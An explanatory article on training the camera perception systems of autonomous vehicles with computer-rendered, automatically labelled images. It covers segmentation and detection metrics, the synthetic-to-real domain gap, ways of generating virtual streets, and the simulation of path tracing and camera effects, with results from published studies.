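# Training the vision systems of autonomous vehicles on computer-rendered images that label themselves

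## What a driving system must see, and why its training images need labels

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus that a computer drives for some or all of a journey. Much of the computer's information comes from cameras. A neural network turns their images into a description of the surroundings, including where the road runs, which shapes are cars and how far away a pedestrian is. Engineers call this perception. The network learns from labelled example images, and people have traditionally labelled them by hand, tracing the outline of every car and kerb. Since about 2016, researchers have also trained perception networks on rendered images, which a graphics program draws from a three-dimensional description of a street. The program already has the position and identity of everything it draws, so it can produce the labels along with the image.

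Perception used to be a clearly separate stage that passed its results to a planning program. Newer "end-to-end" models map camera images straight to driving actions, but they have not yet made labels for roads and cars obsolete. The method in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses labelled road scenes to teach an end-to-end model which parts of an image matter, then drops the perception modules once the car is driving. Other systems keep perception on board. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, radar and lidar readings (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and outputs objects and their meanings. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, this component breaks a scene into dozens of items such as vehicles, pedestrians, fire hydrants, traffic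 cones and the road surface. Its purpose is to let the car react quickly when something appears from behind a parked car.

### The tasks and their labels

A camera behind the windscreen of a car in a German city might capture two cars parked at the kerb, the farther one half hidden by the nearer, a cyclist ahead in the same lane, and a woman waiting at a crossing. This is a quiet scene for a city. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles per image in its finely labelled photographs. Cityscapes covers 50 cities, most of them German, and remains a standard benchmark for street-scene models.

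Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of the frame a class, such as road, car or person. The label is a second image of the same size in which each pixel holds a class number instead of a colour. Cityscapes defines 30 classes and scores 19 of them, leaving out the rare ones. Its annotators drew polygons from the back of the scene to the front so they never had to trace the same boundary twice. A single image took them more than an hour and a half.

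In a class map, the two parked cars form one continuous patch of "car". Instance segmentation separates them by giving each object an identity number. Object detection labels each object with its class and a box around it instead of an outline. The box can be a flat rectangle on the image or a three-dimensional box placed in the street. Driving datasets commonly describe the three-dimensional box with seven numbers: three for position, three for size and one for the direction the object faces. *RealDriveSim* (Jadon, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a rendered driving dataset, also records the object's tilt and whether something hides it or the edge of the frame cuts it off.

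Depth estimation needs a distance for every pixel. An annotator can't tell by eye that the cyclist is 23.4 metres away, so real datasets take depth from laser scanners or pairs of cameras. Motion is even harder to label. The label for optical flow is a small arrow at each pixel, pointing to where the same part of the scene appears in the next frame. For example, an arrow might show that the cyclist's sleeve has moved three pixels left and one down. Tracking requires each object to keep its identity number from frame to frame, even while a van hides it. Jadon and colleagues consider correct labels for optical flow and for hidden objects nearly impossible to make by hand, whatever the budget. Nikolenko (2019) points out in *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* that special sensors offer little help, because the ordinary ones estimate flow with the same algorithms that the labels are meant to test.

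### Learning from labels

Supervised training uses labelled images to produce a working network. The network contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given the street frame, it outputs a probability for each class at each pixel. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.2 at one pixel on the cyclist's sleeve. The training program compares this prediction with the label and computes a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Here the penalty is about 1.6. The program then calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the penalty, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. If the probability later rises to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 0.7. The program repeats this cycle over thousands of images.

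Cyclists cover far fewer pixels than the road, so a network can achieve a fairly low total penalty for its errors while neglecting cyclists. In *The SYNTHIA Dataset*, Ros, Sellart and colleagues (2016) countered this by multiplying the penalty for each class by the inverse of its frequency. They also explain that deep networks need far more labelled examples than older methods, which started from visual features designed by engineers, because a deep network has to learn millions of parameters from raw images. *STELLAR* (2026), a study that trained object detectors on more than 50 million driving examples, still calls the cost of collecting and labelling such data prohibitive.

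The labels that a network is trained on or scored against are called ground truth, though hand-made labels are somewhat less reliable than that name suggests. When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 images from the Cityscapes dataset, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, or 98% after Cordts and colleagues excluded regions that either annotator had marked as unclear. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) found in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* that annotators of KITTI, a driving dataset from the German city of Karlsruhe, drew boxes slightly larger than the cars, by margins that varied from person to person. The annotators also relied on their own judgment to decide whether a car was "partly" or "largely" hidden.

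### How to score a prediction

For segmentation the usual score is intersection over union, or IoU. Say the label gives the cyclist 800 pixels and the network also marks 800, but only 600 of them coincide. The two regions together cover 1,000 pixels, and the IoU is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6. In the notation that Cordts and colleagues use,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the pixels that the network rightly assigns to the class (600), FP those it wrongly adds (200) and FN those it misses (200). They sum the counts over the whole test set before dividing.

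Mean IoU is the average of the IoU scores for each class. If road scores 0.95, car 0.85 and cyclist 0.60, the mean is 0.80. Cyclist counts as much as road, even though it fills far less of the frame. Papers usually multiply the score by 100 and write 80. When Cordts and colleagues gave each pixel position its most common class in the training labels, without using the image, they scored roughly 10. Within a class, a big, close cyclist can outweigh a small, distant one. The Cityscapes benchmark therefore has a second version of the score that corrects for object size, but most papers lead with the plain mean.

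Detection needs a different measure because a detector produces a list of boxes, each with a confidence value, and the list may contain too many boxes or too few. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a labelled box passes a set threshold. A second box on the same car counts as a false detection. As boxes are counted from most to least confident, the share of real objects found (recall) rises, while the share of reported boxes that are correct (precision) tends to fall. Average precision is precision averaged over the range of recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of that over classes. Missed objects, false detections and poorly fitted boxes all lower mAP.

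The threshold matters a good deal when comparing papers. Jadon and colleagues set it at 0.5 for boxes on the image, while *Driving in the Matrix* (Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues, 2016) used 0.7, the usual threshold for cars in KITTI. In *NeuralSRender* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the same detector had an average precision of 35.1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 16.7 on the version of the measure that includes higher thresholds.

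### Labels from the scene description, and their price

A person labelling a photograph has to work out from the picture which objects it shows, whereas a graphics program starts with the objects. To draw the street frame, it uses a list: a road surface, two car models at the kerb, and a cyclist model 23.4 metres ahead, moving at a known speed. As it draws, the program works out which of these surfaces each pixel shows, which is the information a segmentation label records. It can compute distance and motion from the same list. Gaidon and colleagues rendered each moment of their virtual scenes four times, once for the picture and once each for depth, object identity and optical flow. The program can label the half-hidden car just as easily, because it stores the car's full shape, including the parts the camera can't see.

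People still have to model the cyclist and decide which class the model belongs to. But Nikolenko describes the modelling as a one-time investment, after which the number of labelled images has no fixed limit. In the virtual city built by Ros and colleagues, adding a class means assigning a new number to the objects that belong to it.

The drawback of rendered images is the domain gap, the accuracy that a model loses when it trains on one kind of image and then works on another. Jadon and colleagues trained a detector only on rendered images and tested it on Cityscapes photographs, where it scored 48.6 mAP. Further training (fine-tuning) on Cityscapes images raised this to 64.8. The difference does not isolate the gap, because the fine-tuned model had learned from both kinds of image. Their experiment with laser scans measures the gap more directly. A segmentation network scored a mean IoU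 of 28.2 after training on simulated scans alone, and the same network scored 60.3 after training on real ones.

Part of the gap comes from how rendered images look. Lu and colleagues used a neural network to restyle scenes from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to resemble real video. A segmentation model trained on the raw renders scored 32.4 on Cityscapes, and one trained on the restyled versions scored 40.8. The underlying scenes were the same, so appearance, including light and weather, probably accounts for at least those eight points. Which streets the images resemble evidently matters too. In comparisons by Jadon and colleagues, training on Synscapes, a rendered dataset built to match Cityscapes in structure and content, gave a higher score on Cityscapes than training on RealDriveSim (51.7 to 47.4) but a lower score on American street images (35.4 to 38.7). It therefore seems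 too narrow to attribute the whole problem, as Ros and colleagues do, to virtual and real cameras being different sensors.

Ros and colleagues are right, though, that the same problem arises between sets of real images. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues trained one car detector on 2,975 Cityscapes photographs and others on images from a video game, then tested them all on KITTI. On cars of moderate difficulty, the detector trained on photographs scored an mAP of 0.43, while those trained on 10,000 and 50,000 game images scored 0.38 and 0.50. The advantage of the larger game set should be discounted somewhat, because the Cityscapes boxes came from coarse outlines and loose boxes lower the score at an overlap threshold of 0.7. Still, the two sets of photographs from German roads were less interchangeable than one might have guessed.

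### Training on rendered images and testing on them

Computer vision researchers first used rendered scenes to check algorithms. Nikolenko traces the practice to the late 1980s, when researchers needed scenes with known motion to score optical flow methods. Researchers began training on rendered scenes later and piecemeal, for instance with pedestrian detectors that learned from scenes built with the tools of the game *Half-Life 2*. Around 2016, several groups began rendering whole streets for training. Ros and colleagues built a virtual city, Gaidon and colleagues made virtual copies of real KITTI videos, and *Play and Learn* (2016) and *Playing for Data* (2016) each drew labelled images from a video game. In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues wrote that they used synthetic data "not for benchmarking but for training a vision system".

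Researchers and engineers still use rendered images for both training and testing, often with the same simulators, and it is easy to take evidence for one use as evidence for the other. In training, the images change the network's weights. Researchers can then measure the result on real photographs, where the harm from unrealistic rendering appears as a lower score. In testing, the weights stay fixed while an engineer runs a finished model, which may have trained only on real images, through rendered scenes to find out where it fails. A flaw in the rendering can then look like a flaw in the model. For example, if the network misses the cyclist after the engineer adds fog to the street frame, either the network is weak in fog or the simulated fog doesn't look like real fog.

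Gaidon and colleagues noted in 2016 that researchers commonly trained models on synthetic images but had rarely studied systematically how models trained on real images performed on synthetic ones. They ran the same models on the real KITTI videos and on virtual copies, checked that the scores behaved alike, and only then changed the weather or turned the camera in the copies. Most simulated datasets lack a real counterpart for each scene, including the benchmark of more than 250,000 frames that Richter, Hayder and Koltun presented in *Playing for Benchmarks* (2017). *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore proposes measuring the gap between whole datasets by comparing their visual style.

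Similar average scores on real and rendered images do not prove that a model performs the same way on both. Nikolenko cites an optical flow study in which real and high-quality rendered scenes gave about the same average error, but the errors fell in different parts of the image. If a model is trained and tested on images from the same simulator, its score, however high, does not measure the domain gap between simulated and real images.

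## Building the virtual streets

To draw a street, a graphics program needs the shape of the road, the objects along it, their materials and the position of the sun. Researchers have modelled a city by hand, copied recorded drives, written rules that generate new streets, and placed rendered cars in photographs. More recently, they have begun to extract objects from the logs of test vehicles. The source matters because a virtual city without trams gives a network no examples of trams to train on, however good the rendering.

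### A city built by hand

Ros and colleagues built the virtual city for SYNTHIA in Unity, a game engine (software that stores a 3D world and draws it many times a second). They assembled it from reusable blocks, including streets, highways, parks and rural areas, which they could recombine into new districts or give new colours and textures. The city has four seasons, with snow in winter and flowers in spring, and its lighting ranges from full sun to dusk. For one set of 13,400 images, they moved cameras at random through the city at about the height of a car roof, keeping camera positions at least ten metres apart. They took several frames at each position, changing the people, vehicles, light and road surface between frames. A second set of about 200,000 frames was recorded by eight cameras on a virtual car as it drove through the city in each season.

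Such a city is expensive to build, but images of it are then easy to produce. In *Procedural Modeling and Physically Based Rendering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2017), Tsirikoglou, Kronander and colleagues point out that these images become increasingly repetitive because a hand-modelled world is finite. The simulator CARLA began with two towns, which according to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) have 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of drivable road. A car at 50 km/h would cover the larger town in three and a half minutes. The same review rates SYNTHIA's visual quality below that of Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial game that other researchers have used as a source of images.

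Scripts can vary the scenes on a fixed map, within limits. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic, 2026) describes a tool for CARLA that reads the traffic, weather, sensors and random seed from a configuration file. The tool produced nearly a terabyte of labelled data in under an hour. The traffic and weather differ from run to run, but each map's buildings and junctions stay the same, so more data does not mean a greater variety of streets.

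### Copies of recorded drives

A virtual copy of a real drive takes much less modelling. For Virtual KITTI, Gaidon and colleagues chose five KITTI recordings, including a crowded city street, a forest road and a highway. The recordings came with the camera's path, from GPS and motion sensors, and the position, size and heading of every car that annotators had boxed in the laser scans. The team used these measurements to place virtual cars and the main road in Unity. They added side roads, trees and buildings by hand and set the sun by comparing shadows in the real and virtual images. Each world took about one person-day, partly because the team could use ready-made models from Unity's online store.

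NAVER LABS Europe's *Virtual KITTI dataset* lists 50 videos with 21,260 frames, all from the same five virtual worlds. These totals include versions with altered weather or camera angle. The virtual copies are simpler than the originals. Gaidon and colleagues treated only cars as objects of interest and left pedestrians, which are harder to animate, for later work. The car positions come from hand-drawn boxes, so an annotator's mistake shifts the virtual car, but the label still fits the car in the rendered image.

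In *Virtual KITTI 2*, Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020) rendered the same five worlds in a newer version of Unity without changing the geometry or movements. They then trained car detectors on the five real drives, the old copies and the new ones, and tested how well each detector supported tracking on seven other real drives. Tracking accuracy starts at 100% and falls with every missed car, false detection and swapped identity. The detector trained on real video scored 83.9%, against 60.6% for the old copies and 71.5% for the new ones, so better rendering closed almost half of the gap. The experiment can't show how much of the remaining 12-point gap comes from the improvised trees and buildings, the repeated car models or flaws in the new rendering.

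The value of simulated weather depends on how well the effects imitate real weather. Simulated rain lowered one tracker's accuracy by 29.8 points in the old copies and 16.5 in the new ones, while morning light lowered it by 6.4 and 0.9 points. Cabon and colleagues warn that they implemented the effects too differently for a direct comparison, which is a good reason not to treat either rain figure as the accuracy lost in real rain.

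### Streets generated from rules

Rule-based generation, or procedural modelling, replaces the finished city with a program that makes streets. An engineer first gives each parameter a distribution. For example, the road might be anywhere from 6 to 14 metres wide with equal probability, with any whole number of cars from 0 to 10 and the sun between 5 and 60 degrees above the horizon. The program draws one value from each distribution, say 9.2 metres, four cars and 18 degrees. It then lays a strip of asphalt 9.2 metres wide, marks the lanes, lines the edges with kerbs and buildings, and places four car models in the lanes without overlap. With the sun at 18 degrees, a car 1.5 metres tall casts a shadow about 4.6 metres long. After rendering the image, the program discards the street and draws new numbers.

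Tsirikoglou and colleagues varied a much longer list of parameters this way, including road cracks, kerb height, window depth and cloud cover. They built a new world for every image. To limit the work, they created only the geometry that the camera could see, directly or through reflections and shadows. Each added parameter multiplies the number of possible streets. If each has ten settings, three parameters allow 1,000 combinations and four allow 10,000.

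Independent draws can also produce nonsense, such as a six-lane farm track. Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, avoid this by drawing the parameters in order. Their program first picks one of about 20 scenarios, such as a rural two-lane road. The scenario governs the global settings, including the number of lanes, the curve of the road, the sun and the camera angle. These settings determine a set of parallel strips: lanes, pavements, gutters and verges. Objects come last, with vehicles in the lanes, pedestrians and cyclists on the pavements, and houses on the verges. Without the final rendering step, the probability of a scene is

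p(s, g, c, o) = p(s) · p(g | s) · ∏ p(cᵢ | g) · ∏ p(oⱼ | cᵢ),

where s is the scenario, g the global settings, cᵢ a strip, oⱼ an object on a strip, and the vertical bar means "given". The last factor keeps houses out of the traffic.

A generator of this kind produces only the variety that people build into it. The program by Prakash and colleagues had 74 car models but only 20 pedestrians and five bicycles, so a network could train on 25,000 different streets from it and see no more than five different bicycles.

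### Parameters that vary together

Suppose the engineer adds pedestrians, but a mistake in her rules lets them appear only at noon. Half of her 10,000 images show a noon street with a pedestrian, and the other half show an empty street at dusk. Bright pavements and short shadows now predict a pedestrian perfectly. The network can lower its training penalty by using the light to help decide whether an unclear upright shape is a person, even though the light doesn't reveal where the person stands. It may then miss a real pedestrian at dusk. Fresh test images from the same generator would not expose the fault, because they contain the same correlation. The engineer can fix this by setting the presence of pedestrians and the height of the sun independently, so that a pedestrian is equally likely at every sun height, and then counting pedestrians by time of day in the finished images.

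When Prakash and colleagues restricted the virtual vehicles to positions within a lane, their detector became worse at finding parked cars and cars on side streets.

Some correlations are useful, though. Cars stand on roads, so a distant car that fills only a few pixels is easier to recognise with a road beneath it. The engineer has to decide which regularities a driving system may rely on. For example, real streets have fewer pedestrians late at night, but a system that relied on there being none would be dangerous.

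### Matching real frequencies or adding rare cases

The engineer must also decide how often each type of object or person should appear. If one real frame in 1,000 contains a wheelchair user, a set of 20,000 images rendered at that frequency will have about 20 examples. Raising the share to one in ten gives 2,000 examples, in many more positions and lighting conditions.

The extra examples also make the network overestimate how common wheelchair users are. Suppose a blurred shape is four times as likely to appear in a frame with a wheelchair user as in one without. When the shape appears, the chance that the frame contains a wheelchair user is about 0.4% at the real frequency, but about 31% if one frame in ten contains one. A network trained on the enriched images will therefore tend to raise more false alarms. This may be acceptable in a system that must not hit people, but needless braking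 is also dangerous. One compromise is to keep the 2,000 varied examples and give each about a hundredth of the normal weight in the training penalty. This restores the real frequency, but the network also learns less from each example.

Hallyburton and colleagues argue for deliberately choosing how often each situation appears. A real recording contains whatever traffic happened to pass, whereas a simulator can produce dense traffic, abrupt manoeuvres or failing sensors on request. However, their detection experiments vary the camera's viewpoint and do not test how many rare cases to add. Prakash and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They gave their rural, suburban and urban scenarios equal odds instead of matching KITTI, and the detector scored an average precision of 52.5 on KITTI's hardest category of cars. Training on urban scenes alone gave 51.9, suburban scenes 47.7 and rural scenes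 46.0, so the mixture did only slightly better than the best single setting.

### Deliberately unrealistic variation

Domain randomisation takes variety much further and gives up on realism. The idea is that if the training images vary enough, the network will treat a real photograph as one more variation. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) put car models at random positions and angles in empty space, along with floating geometric shapes that the network had to learn to ignore. They covered the cars and shapes with random textures, added random lights and pasted the result over an unrelated photograph, so they didn't have to model a street.

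Some tasks don't need realistic scenes. Nikolenko reports that images of chairs flying across unrelated photographs work well for training models to estimate optical flow, which depends more on local movement than on what the objects are. Detecting cars in traffic is harder. Prakash and colleagues trained the same detector on several kinds of rendered images and tested it on 7,500 real KITTI photographs. The table gives average precision at an overlap threshold of 0.7. KITTI's hard category includes the moderate cars plus smaller and more heavily hidden ones.

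| Training images | Number | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI, plain copies only | 2,200 | 44.8 | 33.6 |
| Virtual KITTI, all variations | 21,000 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Video game images | 200,000 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Domain randomisation | 25,000 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Rule-based streets | 25,000 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Randomised images gave lower scores than rule-based ones even when there were many more of them. In a separate test on the hard category, training on 1,000 rule-based images gave a score of 43.7, while training on 100,000 randomised ones gave 25.6.

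Prakash and colleagues credit the lead over Virtual KITTI and the game to the greater variety of their road layouts. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their car models and rendering. Even the two sets of 25,000 differ in more than layout, since the randomised cars were covered in arbitrary photographs and the others had car paint. The team produced better evidence by keeping their own method but replacing the roads, pavements and trees with random photographs, which lowered the score. Fixing the light at broad daylight did less harm than removing the surroundings or removing the random changes in colour saturation. But KITTI's recordings are mostly sunny, so this result does not show that night scenes can be skipped.

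### Rendered cars in real photographs

Much of the work of building a street goes into scenery that the network needs only as background. In *Augmented Reality Meets Computer Vision*, Abu Alhaija, Mustikovela and colleagues (2017) therefore kept real backgrounds and rendered only cars. They took 200 street photographs in which annotators had already outlined every real car, and made 20 versions of each with up to five rendered cars, drawn from 28 models. To position the rendered cars, the annotators marked free paths on a bird's-eye view of each road.

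A network trained on these 4,000 composites to outline individual cars scored an average precision of 49.7 on real photographs. Training on Virtual KITTI gave 42.8, and fine-tuning that network on the 200 real images raised the score to 48.2. The background mattered a great deal even though the task concerned only cars. With the same cars in front, real streets worked best, followed by Virtual KITTI streets, random photographs and plain black. Training with cars floating at random in space gave noticeably worse results than training with cars on the ground, but random positions on the ground worked about as well as the hand-drawn paths.

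The program lays each rendered car over the photograph, so the car can hide a real one but can't appear behind a real lamp post. Adding more than five cars per image made the results worse, which Abu Alhaija and colleagues attribute to rendered cars covering the small real ones. The method also leaves the rest of the photograph unlabelled. For similar reasons, Tsirikoglou and colleagues argue that it suits coarse labels better than full semantic segmentation.

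### Objects from driving logs

Companies that operate test cars already have recordings of millions of real objects, and software can now turn these recordings into 3D scenes. These scenes include only what the cameras recorded. If a test car passed a parked van on one side, an engineer who turns the van around in the scene will find a hole where the other side should be.

Asset Harvester, a system from the chip company NVIDIA, fills in the missing side (Cao, Ren and colleagues, 2026). It finds the van in the log by its 3D box, crops it out of the video, and discards blurred or blocked views. From one or a few remaining views, a neural network generates 16 pictures spaced evenly around the van. A second network converts these pictures into a cloud of soft coloured blobs that can be drawn from any direction. The process takes 6 to 11 seconds per object, depending on the processor, and also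 works for pedestrians, cyclists and objects such as rubbish bins.

The far side of the van is a plausible guess. That may do little harm in training, since the label "van" is still right even if a door is invented. It would matter more to someone re-creating a particular accident. Cao and colleagues compared the objects with photographs they had held back, using a measure of visual difference in which lower is better. Passenger vehicles scored 0.083 and pedestrians 0.176, so the likenesses seem weaker for people. The check covered 1,472 passenger vehicles but only 41 riders of bicycles, motorcycles and scooters. Cao and colleagues did not train a perception model on the objects, so whether they make good training material remains open.

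### Generative world models

A generative world model is a neural network that produces successive views of an environment without a stored scene and adjusts them to a driver's actions. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it adapted from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model by Google DeepMind. The model produces both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the driving actions, for instance to find out what would have happened if the car had not yielded. They can also rearrange the roads, traffic lights and other road users, or describe the time of day, the weather or a whole scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road.

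Waymo argues that reconstructions break down when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route, while its model's generated views remain realistic. It supports this with selected clips. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo presents the model as a way to prepare and test its driving system and does not mention pixel labels.

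Exact pixel labels would be hard to get from a generative network, because it computes colours from its weights, without the list of objects and surfaces that a graphics program uses to produce labels. An engineer who requests a cyclist in the right-hand lane will probably get one, but the request doesn't determine which pixels the front wheel covers. The network might also place the cyclist a little to the left or add a second one. Someone has to trace the outline by hand or run a segmentation network over the picture, and any mistakes by that network become training labels. Generated lidar data doesn't solve the problem, because the distances are also the network's output and there is no surface to check them against.

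*Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026) reports a labelling problem from factory inspection, where a generative model painted defects onto photographs of flawless parts. A segmentation network reliably outlined compact pits but failed on thin, faint scratches, so the researchers had to label the scratches with the whole region in which they had told the model to paint. They conclude that label accuracy limits this kind of training data more than image quality does. They did not examine street scenes, but a distant lamp post at dusk is also thin and faint, so it may be similarly hard to outline.

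## Rendering the picture and imitating the camera

Once the virtual street is complete, the program has the position of every object but must still compute the colour of each pixel. The colours depend on how it calculates the light in the scene and how closely it imitates a camera. More realism usually takes more computing, and the evidence that it produces a better perception network is mixed.

### Rasterisation and path tracing

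A 3D model consists mostly of small triangles. Rasterisation, the usual method in games, goes through the triangles, works out which pixels each one covers and keeps the one nearest the camera at each pixel. It then colours the pixel from the surface's material and the direction of the sun, and approximates everything else. To find shadows, for example, a game engine can first draw the scene from the sun's position and record how far the light gets in each direction. Any point on the road beyond that distance is in shadow.

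This procedure doesn't easily handle light that bounces from one surface to another, such as from a red van onto a pale pavement. Engines often approximate this light with lighting that they compute in advance for the whole map. Tsirikoglou and colleagues point out that this is worthwhile when the camera takes many images of one map, but not when a program builds a new street for every image.

Path tracing follows light in reverse. The program sends a ray from the camera through a pixel, finds the first surface it meets, picks a random new direction and continues from surface to surface until the path reaches the sun, the sky or a lamp. It does this many times for each pixel and averages the results. The same procedure produces bounced light, soft shadows and reflections in a shop window.

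### The rendering equation

Path tracing estimates the solution to an equation that James Kajiya published in 1986. In the notation of *The Power of Light* (2026), a study of lighting in rendered training images, it reads

L_o(x, ω_o) = L_e(x, ω_o) + ∫_Ω f_r(x, ω_i, ω_o) L_i(x, ω_i) (n · ω_i) dω_i,

where

- x is a point on a surface, such as a car door, and n is the direction pointing straight out of the surface there;
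- ω_o is the direction in which light leaves, for instance towards the camera, and L_o is the amount that leaves that way;
- L_e is the light that the surface itself emits, which is zero for a door but not for a headlamp;
- ω_i is a direction from which light arrives, and L_i is the amount arriving from it;
- f_r describes the material, by giving how strongly it reflects light from direction ω_i into direction ω_o;
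- n · ω_i is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and n;
- the integral over Ω, with its small steps dω_i, adds up all directions in the hemisphere above the surface.

The cosine accounts for slanting light. A beam that arrives at 60 degrees to n spreads over twice the area of one that arrives head-on, so each point receives half as much light.

L_i is the difficult term. The light that reaches the door from the road is the light that leaves the road towards the door, and some of it came from the door. The unknown therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which has an exact solution only for trivial scenes. A path tracer instead averages randomly sampled light paths, and the image is grainy until enough paths have been averaged.

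If the brightness of single paths through a pixel has a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of N independent paths has a standard deviation of 0.4/√N, which is 0.05 for 64 paths and 0.025 for 256. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many paths. Silva, Seoane and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the effects of synthetic data generation*, used 128 to 256 paths per pixel for driving scenes. At that rate, an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels takes roughly 270 to 540 million paths.

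Several rays per pixel also improve the edges of objects. A single ray is infinitely thin, so a pixel on the edge of a lamp post shows either all post or all background. *HyperDrone* (2026), a very fast ray tracer for training robots, averages a two-by-two grid of rays in each pixel. This avoids jagged edges, which a network could otherwise learn to rely on.

Path-tracing times vary widely. *The Power of Light* took about 15 seconds to render an ordinary image and two and a half minutes to render a high-quality one. At the slower rate, 25,000 images would take one such machine 43 days. The driving simulator in *Uni-Gaussians* (2025) took 0.008 seconds to rasterise an image and 0.667 seconds to ray-trace it. That simulator builds its scenes from soft blobs instead of triangles, so the 83-fold difference is only a rough guide to other renderers.

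### From light to pixel values

Even a perfect solution to the rendering equation lacks the effects a camera adds to a photograph. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod* (2026), a study of crop images, divides the gap between synthetic and real images into two parts, one from the scene and one from image formation. The second includes sensor noise, automatic exposure, white balance, darkening towards the corners and file compression.

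A lens spreads the light from each point into a small patch, and a point spread function describes the patch's shape. To imitate the blur, a program replaces every point of the clean image with that patch. The shape usually changes between the centre and the edge of the view, so *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) divides the view into overlapping squares, blurs each with its own function and blends the results. Driving simulators have mostly skipped this step, according to *SS-SFR* (2024). *SOLAS* (2025) adds lens flaws to two simulated fisheye images, but its lens model covers only two degrees on either side of the axis.

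Movement blurs the image too. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres while its camera's shutter is open for a hundredth of a second. With a focal length of 1,590 pixels, a lamp post ten metres ahead and three metres to the side smears across about seven pixels. A path tracer can reproduce this blur by spreading its rays over the time the shutter is open. CARLA's camera images stay sharp at high speed, which *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) lists among the simulator's limitations.

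The sensor then converts light into electrons. Suppose a pixel on a cyclist's dark sleeve collects 100 electrons on average. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation equal to the square root of its mean, here 10 electrons. Engineers call this shot noise. The electronics that read the pixel add read noise, say 3 electrons. Independent errors combine by their squares, and the total noise is

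√(10² + 3²) = √109 ≈ 10.4 electrons,

or about 10% of the signal. A pixel on a sunlit wall with 10,000 electrons has noise of about 100 electrons, which is only 1%. Real images are therefore grainier in the shadows, and a program that adds equally strong noise everywhere misses this. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) models both kinds of noise and varies their strengths at random from half to one and a half times a reference value. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) uses the simpler kind, which ignores brightness, on 41,000 rendered images of traffic signs and lights.

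Doubling the exposure time would bring the sleeve to 200 electrons and cut its relative noise to about 7%. It would also double the motion blur, and the brightest pixels might reach the sensor's limit and turn plain white. Finally, the camera's software corrects for the colour of the light and compresses a wide range of brightness into 256 levels per colour channel, a step called tone mapping. The order of these steps matters because if a program adds the noise before the lens blur, the blur smooths the noise away.

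### Path-traced streets against game images

Tsirikoglou and colleagues tested path tracing on 25,000 of their rule-based streets. They trained two segmentation networks separately on these images, on SYNTHIA and on the video game images from *Playing for Data*, then tested them on Cityscapes photographs. One network, DFCN, had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. Its mean IoU over the 16 classes in the new dataset was 36.9 with the path-traced images, 31.1 with the game images and 20.7 with SYNTHIA. Training on Cityscapes itself gave 67.7.

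The other network, FRRN, was trained from scratch. It scored 31.2 with the path-traced images, even though the three classes missing from them counted as zero, compared with 20.4 for the game images and 21.8 for SYNTHIA. Switching from DFCN to FRRN hurt the game images most. Their score for cars fell from 73.5 to 27.3, while that of the path-traced images rose from 51.0 to 60.5. Tsirikoglou and colleagues conclude that earlier training on photographs can hide part of the domain gap. That seems right, although the two networks also differ in design. The researchers could not separate the effect of the lighting from that of having a new street in every image, and they left the value of realistic light to future work.

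Wrenninge and Unger (2018), in *Synscapes*, took the same approach further. They built a separate scene for each of 25,000 images and varied each scene parameter independently. They path-traced the scenes and simulated the scattering of light in the lens, the sensor's read noise and its response to brightness and colour. To produce a larger version of each image, they ran the sensor simulation again at the new size, because enlarging the finished image would also have enlarged the grain.

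They then trained FRRN and a stronger network, DeepLab, on each rendered dataset. The table gives mean IoU on Cityscapes photographs before and after fine-tuning on Cityscapes training images.

| Training images | DeepLab | DeepLab, fine-tuned | FRRN | FRRN, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synscapes | 50.4 | 78.9 | 45.2 | 74.5 |
| Video game | 32.2 | 77.6 | 20.9 | 70.8 |
| SYNTHIA | 32.7 | 77.5 | 21.8 | 69.9 |
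| Cityscapes only | 76.6 | – | 68.3 | – |

Synscapes far outscored the other rendered datasets, but with DeepLab it still scored 26 points below real images. Fine-tuning shrank its lead over the game from about 18 points to 1.3 with DeepLab, and from 24 points to just under 4 with FRRN. A team with a few thousand labelled photographs for fine-tuning therefore gains much less from the better renders than the first column suggests.

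Wrenninge and Unger stress that Synscapes improved on the DeepLab baseline by 2.3 points, more than twice the gains from the other datasets (1.0 and 0.9). That baseline was their own training run. The model released by DeepLab's developers, also trained on Cityscapes, scored 78.8, almost the same as the fine-tuned Synscapes network.

### Real-image networks on rendered streets

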